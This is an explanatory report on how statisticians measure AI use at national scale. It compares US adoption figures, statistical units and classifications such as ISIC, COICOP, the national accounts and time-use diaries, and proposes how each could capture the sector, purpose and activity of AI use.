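# Measuring what AI systems are used for at national scale

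## What a national figure for AI use has to count

Measuring AI use at national scale means estimating who in a country uses AI, how much they use it and what they use it for. Most of the effort so far has gone into measuring who uses it. The US Census Bureau began asking firms about AI-related technologies in 2018, and since 2023 it has also asked a rotating sample of businesses a short question about AI every two weeks. Pollsters, academic economists, payment companies and AI companies publish figures too, and the results are far apart. Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* compared estimates of the share of US businesses using AI in 2025 and found a range from 9% to 78%.

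Three American figures from around the start of 2026 show how such gaps arise. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, estimates that about 18% of firms were using AI at the end of 2025. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that about 55% of workers in March 2026 said they had used AI on the job. In February 2026, about half of all adults told the Pew Research Center (2026), a polling and research organisation, that they use AI chatbots.

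All three can be true because most American firms are small, while most workers are employed by larger ones. By Allen's figures, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of firms but employ only 27% of workers, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56%. If only those largest firms used AI, the adoption rate would be 0.9% counted by firms and 56% counted by people working at AI-using firms. Actual use is less concentrated in the largest firms, but the two measures still differ widely. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports both from a single survey, with adoption at 18% of firms, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

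The workers' figure also needs to come down. The 55% are people who have used AI for at least one of 11 listed tasks, and 30% of them had not used it at all in the week before the survey. Without them, about 39% of workers remain, not far above 32%. The real gap is a little wider, because some people at AI-using firms never use AI, so the 32% overstates the number of actual users there. Other differences probably explain the rest. The firm survey leaves out government offices and self-employed people without staff. The person who fills in the form may not know what colleagues do, or may think a few chatbot questions too trivial to report. Allen doubts that use hidden from employers still explains much. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) similarly attributes an older, wider version of the gap, 35% to 40% of workers against 5% to 7% of firms, mostly to measurement.

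As for the half of all adults, that group includes students, retired people and everyone who uses a chatbot only at home.

### Adoption and use

All three figures measure AI adoption, meaning whether a firm or person uses AI at all in a given period. They do not measure AI use, which covers who uses AI, what they do with it, and how much they use it. Goldschlag gives the example of two businesses, one whose workers need AI to make what it sells and one that has only automated its customer service. A yes-or-no question counts both as adopters without distinguishing between them.

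The share of people who use AI depends on how often someone must use it to count as a user. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 16% of US employees used AI daily in their role, 32% used it at least a few times a week, and 53% used it at least a few times a year. A count of users also leaves out how long they use it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, in which more than two thirds use AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, under 4% of a 40-hour week.

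Adoption was a reasonable measure while few people used AI. It becomes less useful as more people do, because a figure near 100% can hardly move, however much people's use of AI changes. Workplace adoption in the United States has not reached that point. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, describe adoption of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) as widespread but shallow. More than 20% of workers use it in four out of five detailed occupations, but more than 70% use it in only one out of six.

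### Choosing what to count

A statistical unit is what a statistician counts. AI use has at least six possible units, and the choice among them largely determines the figure.

The firm is the traditional unit for business statistics. Statistical offices already know each firm's industry and size, so counting the firms that use AI shows where in the economy it is used. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, plotted the Census figures up to October 2026, which show that about 41% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, against 23% of those with one to four. But a firm where one employee uses AI counts the same as a firm that has rebuilt its whole operation around it.

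Payment records don't depend on anyone's memory. Ramp, a company that manages business spending, publishes an index of how many of its customers pay for an AI product. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) cites the index as showing that more than half of all businesses did so in September 2026, but it covers only Ramp's customers. It also misses free tools and AI features inside other software. The investor Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares Ramp's 55.9% for September with the Census Bureau's 19.8% for the period to early May, and points out that a company may also pay for a subscription its staff rarely open. Payments are therefore good evidence of demand for AI products but rather weak evidence of how they are used.

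Counting individual people captures AI use that the person filling in a firm's survey doesn't know about, and it connects that use to age, sex, education and job. The U.S. Census Bureau found that 46% of workers with a bachelor's degree had used AI to interpret, translate or summarise information, against 16% of those with a high school diploma or less. Figures for individuals are often confused with figures for households, where one user is enough for a household of five to count. In a June 2025 survey described in USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026), over half of adults reported that someone in their household had used AI in the previous two months. The same page opens by giving 57% as the share of *Americans* who have used AI tools, which is apparently the same result.

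Counting hours shows how much AI matters in a working day better than counting users does, because someone who uses AI all afternoon counts for more than someone who uses it for ten minutes. The resulting figures are much smaller. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) estimate in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* that generative AI saved 2.2% of all US work hours in the first quarter of 2026, up from 1.6% a year earlier. That estimate relies on workers' guesses about how long the job would have taken without AI, which is hard to know. The FRED Blog also tracks hours assisted by AI, a series from the same survey that requires less guesswork. Neither series handles unattended AI well. If a programmer starts an AI agent at six and goes home, it is unclear how many hours of use to count.

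A conversation is an exchange between a user and a chatbot, from the first message to the last. AI companies hold the records, and several have sorted samples of them by subject. These records show what people ask for more directly than any other source. But a count of conversations includes a person fifty times if they start fifty, and leaves out people who start none.

The last unit is the token, a fragment of text, often a word or part of one, that language models read and write. AI companies commonly charge by the token, so tokens measure the volume of computing and, roughly, the money spent on it. Allen notes that researchers have only begun to study tokens, and that heavy consumption in a few fields such as software engineering might by itself justify much of the investment in AI. Token counts are misleading for most social questions. A parent's question about a child's medicine takes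 a few hundred tokens, while an agent rewriting a company's billing software can take many millions, so a national total in tokens would mostly reflect software work.

### Sector, purpose, activity and delegation

Whatever the unit, a figure for AI use also needs a description of the use. Four properties do most of the work.

*Sector* is the industry of the organisation for which somebody uses the AI. A hospital bookkeeper who has a chatbot check an invoice is using AI in health care, because the industry code describes the hospital, not the bookkeeper's occupation. These codes follow ISIC, the United Nations' standard classification of economic activities, or a national version of it. Allen points out that drug companies fall under manufacturing, which may partly explain why health care looks like a slow adopter.

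*Purpose* is what the user is using AI for. Asking what to cook with leftover rice is part of running a household for someone cooking at home and paid work for a caterer. Knowing that a person has a job is not enough to determine the purpose. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* (2026) found in a March 2026 survey that half of employed Americans who had used AI in the past week did so mainly for personal tasks.

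*Activity* is what the user asks the AI to do. Making an angry email polite is editing, whether the email goes to a client or to a landlord.

*Delegation* is how much of the task the user hands over to the AI. A traveller can ask which trains run to Lyon on Friday, or have an AI agent pick the train, pay for it and put it in the calendar.

Analysts who confuse these get wrong answers, and activity and purpose are the easiest pair to confuse. Bick and colleagues examined what happens when AI companies sort conversations into the tasks of O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks belonging to each occupation. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified as "Edit written materials or documents", yet only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. The economists' explanation is that a lawyer edits while drafting a contract and a scientist edits while writing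 up results. O*NET treats the editing in both cases as part of the larger task. Software that reads only the conversation can detect the editing but usually can't tell that the user is a lawyer, so it assigns the generic label.

### Samples and logs

Official statistics are figures that a government's statistical office produces for public use, normally with published methods and a legal duty to keep individual answers confidential. They have some advantages over private figures. The Census Bureau draws its business samples from a list of all non-farm employers and tests its questions beforehand. Goldschlag observes that a private company can stop publishing figures whenever they no longer benefit the company.

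Most official surveys use a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Because these probabilities are known, statisticians can estimate how far the result is likely to be off by chance. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults. For a share of one half, the usual formula gives a 95% margin of 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 5,119), or about 1.4 percentage points either way, and somewhat more after the adjustments that real surveys need. A difference between 18% and 55% is much too large to be due to chance.

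The margin of error covers only chance differences between the sample and the population. It does not cover bias from people who refuse, and only 10% to 15% of the firms in the Census Bureau's two-weekly survey respond. Nor does it apply in the same way to panels of volunteers. Bick and colleagues recruit respondents from a commercial online panel of about 15 million people who signed up, which they acknowledge is not a random sample of Americans. They set quotas and weights so that the sample matches the population on age, education, income and other traits, but people who answer online surveys for money may still be more comfortable with chatbots than other people. The economists reasonably check this by comparing their figure for ChatGPT adoption with that of a survey that drew its sample from postal addresses and included people without internet access, and the two agree closely.

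Usage logs, the records of conversations and requests that an AI company holds, have nearly the opposite strengths to surveys. They do not depend on anyone's memory, can include millions of records, and contain the wording of each request. But a log covers only one company's customers and leaves out people who avoid AI, so researchers cannot calculate a share of the population from it alone. It also seldom contains the user's job, industry or reason for asking. Surveys can collect these details quickly, but respondents will not remember everything they asked a chatbot the week before.

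### What counts as AI

A national figure for AI use requires respondents and statisticians to mean the same thing by "AI". The definition with the widest official standing comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that sets many statistical standards, and was revised in 2023. It describes an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce an output, for example a forecast, a text, a recommendation or a decision, which can affect the physical world or a virtual one. The system does this for explicit or implicit objectives, and systems vary in how autonomously they act and whether they keep adapting after release. A payroll program that multiplies hours by a wage is not an AI system under this definition, because it follows a rule that a programmer wrote instead of inferring how to produce its output. A spam filter that has learned from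 examples which messages look suspicious does qualify.

Taken literally, then, the definition covers nearly everyone with a smartphone, since spam filters, route planners and photo search all qualify. Most of these people would tell a pollster that they do not use AI. Goldschlag lists this problem among the main obstacles to measurement and notes that workers may not know they are using AI when it is built into specialised software. Their firm may not know either. Payment data do not help, because an invoice for accounting software or a customer database has no separate line for AI. Logs help only if the supplier of that software keeps and shares them.

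The undercount will probably grow as software makers build AI into products that people already own. If a survey did catch every case, its figure would be close to 100% and would no longer distinguish one person from another. Pollsters avoid both problems by asking about something respondents can recognise, such as chatbots or generative AI, although this leaves out embedded AI. That seems the better choice for now, provided that the published figure is labelled as use of chatbots or generative AI rather than of AI in general.

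### Requirements on a classification

Once the terms are defined, someone has to sort the cases into categories. The UN Statistics Division's *Best Practice Guidelines for Developing International Statistical Classifications* (2022) defines a statistical classification as a set of categories for a variable in a survey or an administrative file, and its requirements would apply to any list of AI uses.

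The list must have a place for every use, so in practice it needs a residual category, which statisticians tend to label "not elsewhere classified". This category is for uses that are clear but fit none of the named categories. The guidelines warn against putting vague answers there. "I used it for some work stuff" is an imprecise answer about paid work, so it belongs at a broad level of the list. If both kinds of answer go in the residual category, nobody can tell whether people have found a new use for AI or given a vague answer.

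Each case must fit only one category in a list. If "editing" and "legal drafting" are in the same list, a conversation in which a lawyer polishes a contract fits both, and the totals depend on who did the sorting. Separate lists for purpose and activity solve this problem because the conversation gets one code in each, but other overlaps remain. For example, if a teacher writes a quiz for her class and also tries it on her own son, coders need a rule about which purpose takes priority, and the rule has to be published before coding starts. The guidelines add that coders must be able to tell the categories apart using the information they will have. A distinction that is clear to the user but doesn't appear in the text of the conversation fails this requirement for logs, though it may meet it for surveys.

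The categories must also stay the same long enough to allow comparison. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking firms about AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about AI in any business function. Goldschlag reports that the share answering yes went from 10% to 17%. Hardly any of the increase was new adoption. The UN Statistics Division accepts such breaks when the world has changed, and names ways to bridge them: a table matching old categories to new ones, a recalculation of past figures on the new basis, or a period in which coders assign both codes to every case. Assigning both codes is the most reliable method, and the one that a statistical office has to plan and pay for before the change.

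## Industry codes and spending categories: ISIC and COICOP

Statistical offices already maintain classifications that meet these requirements, and two of them come close to what is needed to measure AI use. ISIC sorts producers by industry, and COICOP sorts household spending by purpose. Both long predate the widespread use of chatbots, and neither fits AI use as it stands.

### How a producer gets its ISIC code

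The International Standard Industrial Classification of All Economic Activities (ISIC) has 22 lettered sections, which are subdivided into 87 two-digit divisions, 258 three-digit groups and 463 four-digit classes. A clothing wholesaler belongs to section G (wholesale and retail trade), division 46 (wholesale), group 464 (household goods) and class 4641 (textiles, clothing and footwear). Each producer has exactly one code at each level.

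Before assigning ISIC codes, a statistician has to decide what counts as one producer. The United Nations Statistics Division's *Introduction to ISIC, Rev. 5* (2025) sets out four options, which differ in whether they split a business by location, by line of work, by both or by neither. An *enterprise* is the whole business. A *local unit* is everything it does at one place, a *kind-of-activity unit* is everything it does in one line of work, and an *establishment* is one line of work at one place. A company that brews beer in one town and runs a hotel in another is a single enterprise with two establishments. Any of the four can be given an ISIC code, but the codes suit kind-of-activity units and establishments best, because each of these covers one line of work, which a single code can describe accurately.

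Many businesses still do several things, and the code then follows the principal activity, meaning the line of work that contributes most to value added. Value added is roughly what a business earns from its output minus what it pays other businesses for materials and services. What the business looks like doesn't matter. A shipyard that only breaks up old ships belongs in class 3830, with waste recovery, although it may closely resemble the yards in class 3011 that build them. (ISIC's "economic activity" is a line of production. It has nothing to do with the activity of an AI user, such as drafting or translating.)

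With several lines of work, coders go from the top of the hierarchy down. The United Nations Statistics Division illustrates the method with an enterprise that has nine:

| Section | Class | Line of work | Share of value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2512 | Making metal tanks and containers | 7% |
| C | 2816 | Making lifting and handling equipment | 8% |
| C | 2821 | Making farm and forestry machinery | 3% |
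| C | 2822 | Making metal-forming machinery and machine tools | 21% |
| C | 2824 | Making mining and construction machinery | 8% |
| C | 2930 | Making motor vehicle parts | 5% |
| G | 4610 | Wholesale for a fee or on contract | 7% |
| G | 4659 | Wholesale of other machinery and equipment | 28% |
| N | 7110 | Architecture and engineering services | 13% |

The coder first adds up the shares by section. Manufacturing (C) has 52%, wholesale (G) 35% and professional services (N) 13%, so the enterprise is a manufacturer, and the coder then considers only its manufacturing lines. Division 28, machinery, accounts for 40 of the 52 points. Within that division, group 282 has 32 points and group 281 has 8. The largest class in group 282 is 2822, metal-forming machinery, with 21 points, so the coder assigns the enterprise to that class. Choosing the largest class directly would have put the enterprise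 in wholesale, even though most of its activity is manufacturing.

Few people now assign ISIC codes by hand. The United Nations Statistics Division's *Practical Cases in ISIC, Rev. 5* (2025) advises statistical offices to rely mainly on software, including machine learning, to match business descriptions to classes, and to have people check special cases and a small sample of the rest. It also suggests a "case law center", a record of past rulings that helps coders classify unusual businesses consistently.

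### Seventy-five years of revisions

The United Nations adopted the original ISIC in 1948 and revised it in 1958, 1968, 1990, 2002, 2008 and 2024. Each revision is a compromise between keeping up with new industries, matching regional classifications and staying close to the previous version. The classification grew from 292 classes in Revision 3 to 463 in Revision 5.

ISIC Revision 5 took about five years. Work began in June 2019, and the UN Statistical Commission endorsed the structure in 2023 and the complete text in 2024. In the official table linking Revision 4 to Revision 5, only 288 of the 603 entries connect one old class to one new class. For the rest, statisticians have to divide or merge old figures, usually with incomplete information about how to do so. A statistical office that rewrote its AI categories every year would face this problem every year.

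Sixteen years between ISIC revisions is too long to keep up with AI. The United Nations Statistics Division reports that a UN committee of classification experts agreed in October 2023 to set up a permanent task team for ISIC and the related classification of products. This could allow smaller, more regular updates.

### An industry code and its limits

Surveys routinely use these codes to report AI adoption by industry. ISIC works well for this because its categories, such as hospitals, banks and builders, are recognisable and figures from different countries are broadly comparable.

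A firm's ISIC code doesn't show what the firm uses AI for. If one insurer uses AI to assess photographs of damaged cars and another uses it to write job advertisements, both count as insurers that use AI. The code doesn't reflect the firm's technology either. Revision 5 abolished the distinction between shops that sell online and shops that sell in person, and its criteria don't distinguish digital from other ways of delivering a service. By the same logic, a translation agency that replaced most of its translators with AI would presumably still be classified as a translation agency.

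Giving each business only one code also loses information. Suppose only the engineers in the enterprise above use AI. If the survey covers enterprises, their use counts as AI use in machinery manufacturing. If it covers establishments, and the engineers have their own office, the same use counts under engineering services. Statistics Canada's *Revising the North American Industry Classification (NAICS) Canada 2022 Version 1.0* (2026) warns that coding large, complex companies to a single sector can misrepresent what they do, and that broad levels of the classification are safer for them than detailed ones. This matters for AI because the largest firms are the most likely to use it.

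ISIC hardly captures private use of AI. It classifies production, and its only place for what households produce for themselves is section U, which groups it all as "undifferentiated". Planning the week's meals with a chatbot might just fit there, but asking it to invent a bedtime story or settle an argument about football isn't production in the statistical sense, so it has no industry code. This is a large gap, because half of employed AI users use it mainly for personal tasks, according to the Epoch AI survey.

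### No separate code for AI

Counting the businesses that supply AI is harder than counting those that use it, because ISIC has no class for them. Revision 5 split the old information and communication section in two, and AI suppliers belong in the new section K, which covers telecommunications, programming, computing infrastructure and other information services. *International Standard Industrial Classification (ISIC) Rev 5*, by Hancock, the chair of the UN committee on statistical classifications, lists the changes. Video game development has its own class, 6211, but a company that develops AI models would probably fall into 6219, "other computer programming activities", alongside firms that write payroll software. A company that mostly rents out computing power would go to 6310, whether its customers train AI models or host websites. A search company with a chatbot would stay in 6390,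 with web search portals, as long as search adds more value than the chatbot.

The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts gave one reason for leaving AI out of ISIC in *DZ.7 Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, a guidance note for revising the international accounting rules behind GDP. The note describes the need for an AI industry in ISIC as "less clear (and urgent)" than the need for AI product codes. Businesses were developing AI in-house or buying it from existing software and consulting firms, so AI looked like "a new product line rather than a new line of businesses". This was a sensible reading of the principal-activity rule, under which an industry exists only where enough businesses get most of their value added from the same activity, but it is dated now that some large companies sell little except AI models.

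North America has its own system, NAICS, which Canada, Mexico and the United States revise together every five years. The next version is due in 2027. Statistics Canada's *What We Heard Report, North American Industry Classification System (NAICS) Canada 2027* describes proposals for new industries, including social media influencers and renewable energy, and a request to mention data centres among the examples. It describes no proposal for an AI industry. The final Canadian decisions, in spring 2026, added six industries, including electric vehicle batteries, short-term rentals and workforce accommodation.

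The agenda item closest to AI was subsector 518, which contains data centres and web hosting. Someone had said it needed review because data centres play a growing role in AI and cloud computing. Statistics Canada postponed the review to the next revision because research on the Canadian situation was only beginning and the three countries had not discussed the subject in their meetings. In the United States, the White House budget office (OMB) had invited proposals in December 2024 through its notice *Statistical Policy Directive No. 8 North American Industry Classification System (NAICS)* (2024). But changes down to the fifth digit of the code generally need the agreement of all three countries, so a joint AI category for 2027 was not feasible without those discussions.

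Even an approved code takes years to reach published figures. The Census Bureau expects to finish moving most of its business surveys from the 2017 codes to the 2022 codes by the end of 2027. At that pace, an AI industry code adopted in the 2032 revision would appear in most American data around 2037.

AI's omission from NAPCS, the North American classification of goods and services, is harder to defend, because the guidance note's own argument would put AI there, as something many kinds of business sell. Statistics Canada's *What We Heard Report, North American Product Classification System (NAPCS) Canada 2027* lists no proposals or requests concerning AI. The public proposals concerned farm animals, potatoes, seafood and lighting, and requests from inside the agency and its partner countries concerned electric vehicle parts, lithium, energy storage, space ports and products of the bioeconomy.

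The American Enterprise Institute's *New Approaches to Characterize Industries* (2025), a collection from a Washington think tank, argues that traditional classifications fail to capture the spread of generative AI, and promotes alternatives such as tracking where skilled people move between employers. This criticism is fair for suppliers of AI but less so for its users. An AI industry code would identify companies such as model developers, but a hospital that started using their products would still be classified as a hospital, as it should be. The spread of AI among hospitals is better measured with survey questions, which can be changed in months.

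### AI in the national accounts

The System of National Accounts is the international standard for calculating GDP and related figures. Its 2008 version doesn't mention AI. The 2025 version follows a recommendation of the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts and lists AI as an "of which" item under computer software, meaning a separate line that shows part of the software total. Investment in AI systems already counted as investment in software, so the new line adds nothing to GDP.

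The guidance note also defines AI as a computer program operating a system that emulates human recognition, reasoning, communication and prediction. This definition differs from the OECD's and is arguably narrower, so a spam filter might count as AI in one set of official figures and as ordinary software in another. The note puts the cost of preparing training data under data, because counting it under AI as well would inflate investment. It counts AI built into a machine as part of the machine, so a farmer's purchase of a self-driving tractor is recorded as a tractor, and the AI remains an asset of the company that made it.

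Subscriptions matter most for measuring use. A licence counts as an asset if the buyer expects to use it in production for more than a year and takes on the risks and rewards of owning it. Regular payments without a long-term contract count as payments for a service. By that rule, a firm's monthly payments for chatbot accounts are running costs, like its electricity bill, rather than investment. The AI line under software therefore covers systems that firms build or buy outright but misses these subscriptions, a very common way of using AI at work.

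A product code could fill some of this gap. National accountants compile supply and use tables, which show who produced each product and which industries and households bought it. If AI services had their own row, the table would show how much each industry spent on them. The guidance note recommended specific categories for AI in the UN's Central Product Classification for similar reasons, and added that business surveys would need more detailed questions to collect the data.

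Without such codes, accountants can build a satellite account, a separate set of figures that regroups existing data around a theme. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates American GDP, has produced them for outdoor recreation, tourism, the marine economy and the digital economy. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) explains that the method suits areas that standard industry codes don't identify or that span several industries. AI is such an area. An earlier BEA working paper (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) set out a framework for an AI account centred on production. The paper noted that most research had looked at the uses of AI and that little was known about who produces it.

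BEA has had to estimate the effects of AI indirectly because no line in the US accounts identifies AI. The main model in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* links AI to higher productivity, lower use of inputs and a shift towards younger and relatively less educated workers, but the results weaken under a different assumption about when AI became pervasive. These estimates are a fragile basis for policy, and better data on who uses AI, and since when, would remove some of the guesswork.

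Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, make the most ambitious estimate. They treat AI production as a single industry and put it at about $250 billion in the United States in 2025, somewhat under 1% of GDP. After adjusting for quality, they estimate that it grows by about 2,600% a year, or 27-fold. Quality adjustment means that if the same dollar buys ten times as much AI output of the same quality, production counts as having risen tenfold even if spending is unchanged. This adjustment accounts for nearly all of the estimated growth, and its largest component is progress in algorithms, which is difficult to price. The $250 billion figure is more reliable. Korinek and McKelvey want statistical agencies to start on AI satellite accounts now, and the case for doing so is good. But such an account would measure how much AI the economy produces and perhaps who pays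 for it. It would record a school's AI spending the same way whether the school used AI for lesson plans or payroll.

### COICOP and spending by purpose

The Classification of Individual Consumption According to Purpose (COICOP) groups spending by what it is for. Statisticians use it to design household budget surveys, weight consumer price indices and compare living standards between countries. Its origins go back to labour statisticians who met in Geneva in the 1920s and sorted family spending into food, clothing, housing, fuel and light, furniture, and miscellaneous. The current version, in the United Nations' *Classification of Individual Consumption According to Purpose 2018* (2023), has 15 divisions, 63 groups, 186 classes and 338 subclasses. Thirteen divisions cover household spending, and the other two cover what charities and governments spend on individual people, for example on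 health care and schooling.

COICOP is one of four classifications by purpose in the national accounts. The other three cover the outlays of government, non-profit institutions and producers (COPP). The idea that a business's spending has a purpose separate from its industry is therefore already official, though much less familiar than the industry codes.

COICOP classifies transactions, meaning money that households have paid or owe for goods or services. The United Nations manual describes the units as expenditures on goods and services, "not on purposes per se". The classification groups together products that its designers judged to fulfil the same purpose, such as nourishment, travel or the treatment of illness, without asking households why they bought them.

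Classifying spending by purpose is difficult when a product has several uses, so COICOP generally assigns the product to its predominant purpose. Motor fuel counts as transport, even when it goes into a boat or a generator. Bicycles also count as transport because that is their main use in China, Africa, South-East Asia and the flatter countries of Europe, where most of them are bought. A Swiss family's mountain bikes are therefore transport even if the family uses them only for recreation. Camper vans count as recreation, and basketball shoes count as clothing.

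Similarly, if an invoice lists a separate price for each item in a bundle, each item goes to its own category. Otherwise, the whole sum goes to the category of the bundle's main purpose. The only exceptions are package holidays and telecommunications bundles, which have their own categories.

### A subscription, a free chatbot and a phone

A household's monthly fee for a general-purpose chatbot is a transaction, so COICOP covers it. When software delivers some other service, COICOP classifies the payment under that service. A taxi ordered through an app belongs under passenger transport, and a dating app subscription belongs under other services. A general chatbot has no such outside service behind it, so the fee counts as software. It falls in division 08 (information and communication), group 08.2 (software, excluding games) and subclass 08.2.0.0, whose notes explicitly include "software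 subscriptions and use of online software". The same subclass contains operating systems, photo editors and spreadsheets.

A more specialised product, such as an AI language trainer, could well be classified differently, because COICOP puts foreign-language learning software with books, in subclass 09.7.1.1. A general chatbot would still count as software even if a family used it only to practise Spanish. COICOP codes therefore give less information about an AI product's purpose when the product is more general.

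National statistical offices could at least separate AI from other software. The United Nations manual allows countries to subdivide its categories as long as the parts add up to the original, and the UN's food agency has added 269 codes for food this way. A sixth digit under 08.2.0.0 could identify AI subscriptions without harming international comparisons. However, offices might not publish the resulting figures. Statistics Netherlands' *Consumer price index from 2026* says that its price index will leave out some categories with little spending and that no figures will appear for them.

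If the same household uses the free version of the chatbot, there is no payment to classify. National accountants sometimes estimate a value where no money changes hands, as they do for the housing that owner-occupiers provide to themselves, food that households grow and eat, some banking services, and goods and services that governments and non-profit institutions supply free or nearly free. They do not do this for a free chatbot from a private company, so its use does not appear in the accounts. If a public health service offered patients a similar chatbot, its cost could appear in division 15, under government spending on health, even if people asked both chatbots the same questions.

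The remaining case is a phone with AI features built in. When hardware and software are bought together, COICOP classifies the payment under the main product, which is generally the hardware. The phone therefore belongs in subclass 08.1.2.0, mobile telephone equipment, and its AI features are not recorded separately. If the phone comes with a monthly contract that doesn't price it separately, the whole payment falls under 08.3.2.0, mobile communication services. Either way, the recorded spending doesn't depend on how much the owner uses the AI.

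### What to borrow

ISIC can supply the sector codes for AI use almost unchanged. Statistical offices know how to assign them, and they mean the same thing in surveys of firms and in surveys of workers who name their employer. The code should describe the smallest unit that respondents can identify, normally the establishment, so that a machinery company's engineers are not automatically counted under manufacturing. It should be blank for private use, such as writing a bedtime story, because assigning an industry there would only add noise.

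COICOP contributes the idea that what something is for deserves its own classification, separate from what it is and who made it. But its method needs changing, because it assigns a purpose to a product once and applies it to every buyer. This works tolerably for bread but badly for products such as bicycles, which people use for both transport and recreation. General chatbots are an extreme case of the same problem. Work and personal use are so evenly matched that any predominant purpose assigned to the whole product would be wrong for about half its users, and often wrong for the same user an hour later. The purpose therefore has to be assigned to each use. The predominant-purpose rule can still help code a single conversation that serves more than one purpose, such as one that begins with a work email and ends with a birthday present.

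Counting transactions also misses much AI use, because so much of it is free. Time is a better candidate, since people spend it on free and paid services alike, and statisticians have collected time-use diaries for decades.

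## Time-use surveys as a model

In a time-use survey, respondents record what they do over 24 hours in a diary, and statisticians average the diaries to estimate how many minutes a day people spend on work, cooking, travel or television. AI use is hard to measure this way because most uses are short and happen during other activities.

### How a diary becomes a statistic

The United States has run the American Time Use Survey (ATUS) every year since 2003. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes the procedure in *American Time Use Survey*, a chapter of its methods handbook. Respondents are civilians aged 15 or over from households that have finished eight interviews for the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey used to calculate the unemployment rate. The bureau therefore knows their age, education and job before the diary interview begins.

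In a telephone time-use survey, the interviewer asks "At 4 a.m. yesterday, what were you doing?" and works forward through the next 24 hours. Respondents describe each activity in their own words and, for most activities, say where they were and who was with them. Interviewers repeat the word "yesterday" so that people describe the actual day rather than a typical one. A single day is poor evidence about one person, who may have been ill or on a plane, but these differences average out over thousands of people and a whole year.

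The diary format also limits exaggeration. Someone estimating their weekly hours of housework can name any number, but the entries in a diary have to add up to the 1,440 minutes in a day, so extra housework has to replace time recorded for something else. The published averages include people who did none of the activity, so if 10% of people do something for 20 minutes, the population average is two minutes.

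Coders then give each activity a six-digit code. Making the bed is 020101, where 02 stands for household activities, 0201 for housework, and 020101 for interior cleaning. Laundry is 020102, and housework that fits nowhere else is 020199. There are 17 major categories like household activities, plus one for entries that nobody can code. Two coders code each diary independently, and a third person settles their disagreements. All the coders also work as interviewers, so they know how much detail to ask for on the phone.

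Time-use surveys can code the same behaviour differently depending on its purpose. After the diary, interviewers ask whether the respondent did any of the activities for a job or other pay, so babysitting for money counts as an income-generating activity instead of childcare. The survey thus assigns a purpose to each episode, whereas COICOP does not assign one to each purchase.

### ICATUS and the production boundary

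The United Nations maintains the International Classification of Activities for Time-Use Statistics (ICATUS 2016). It follows the definition of work that labour statisticians adopted at an international conference in 2013, under which work includes any production of goods or services, paid or unpaid, for other people or for one's own use. Division 1 is employment. Divisions 2 to 5 cover unpaid work: making goods for the household's own use, domestic chores, care of family members, and volunteering, traineeships and other unpaid work. Divisions 6 to 9 cover learning, social life, leisure and self-care.

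This arrangement lets statisticians relate diary entries to the production boundary, which separates activities that count towards GDP from those that do not. Paid jobs and growing vegetables for the family (division 2) fall inside the boundary, while cooking the vegetables (division 3) and feeding them to a toddler (division 4) fall outside. Division 5 lies partly on each side. A country that coded AI use with ICATUS could report how much of it supports paid work, how much supports unpaid work, and how much of that unpaid work is not counted in GDP.

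### Two minutes in the middle of cooking

Suppose a man spends 40 minutes making dinner and twice takes a minute to ask a chatbot for a buttermilk substitute. When an interviewer phones the next day, he will say only that he cooked. Paper diaries are no better at recording such brief use. Insee's *Time Use Survey 2025-2026* (2026) explains that each line of the French survey's diary stands for 10 minutes. A one-minute question would fill a tenth of a line.

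Survey designers could add a code for using AI, let respondents report AI as a secondary activity, or ask of each episode whether they used AI for it. The cooking example would look different in each case:

| Method | Cooking | AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Separate activity code | 38 minutes | 2 minutes, with no link to cooking |
| Secondary-activity field | 40 minutes | 2 minutes, at the same time as cooking |
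| "AI used?" mark on each episode | 40 minutes | 40 minutes of cooking marked as AI-assisted |

A separate code for AI works when the AI is the main activity, as in an hour's conversation with a companion chatbot. It works badly when the AI is a tool, because it replaces the code for the task the AI was used for. It also distorts comparisons over time. Coders would move minutes from old categories to the new one, so cooking time would appear to fall as chatbots spread, even if people cooked for as long as before.

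A secondary-activity field, which European diaries already have, avoids both problems. Without it, diaries would miss a lot of activity. In *A validation study of the Eurostat harmonised European time use study (HETUS)*, British participants wore cameras while they kept a diary. The camera records showed 54 minutes a day of eating as the main activity, but 115 minutes once the researchers included eating done alongside something else. Television rose from 64 to 101 minutes and reading from 30 to 43. The participants were few and mostly university-educated, so the exact minutes may not hold for the British population, but the gaps are large. Even with a secondary-activity field, few people would write down a brief AI query unprompted, because it is easier to forget than a meal.

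ATUS has no general field for secondary activities. For two subjects that matter to policy, care of children under 13 and care of older people, interviewers ask after the diary whether respondents gave care while doing something else. This is a useful precedent for measuring AI use.

The mark on each episode has a close model in the Harmonised European Time Use Survey (HETUS), a common design for national surveys. The European Commission's 2018 guidelines for HETUS added a diary column in which respondents note whether they used a computer, smart device, the internet or similar technology "for doing this". The column let the designers keep the activity codes nearly unchanged. The two broader levels stayed the same, and the most detailed level grew from 108 codes to 116. As *Time use diary design for our times* (2025) points out, analysts can then compare or add up the time people spend on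 computing itself and the time in which they use a device for something else. A column for AI would allow the same analysis of AI use.

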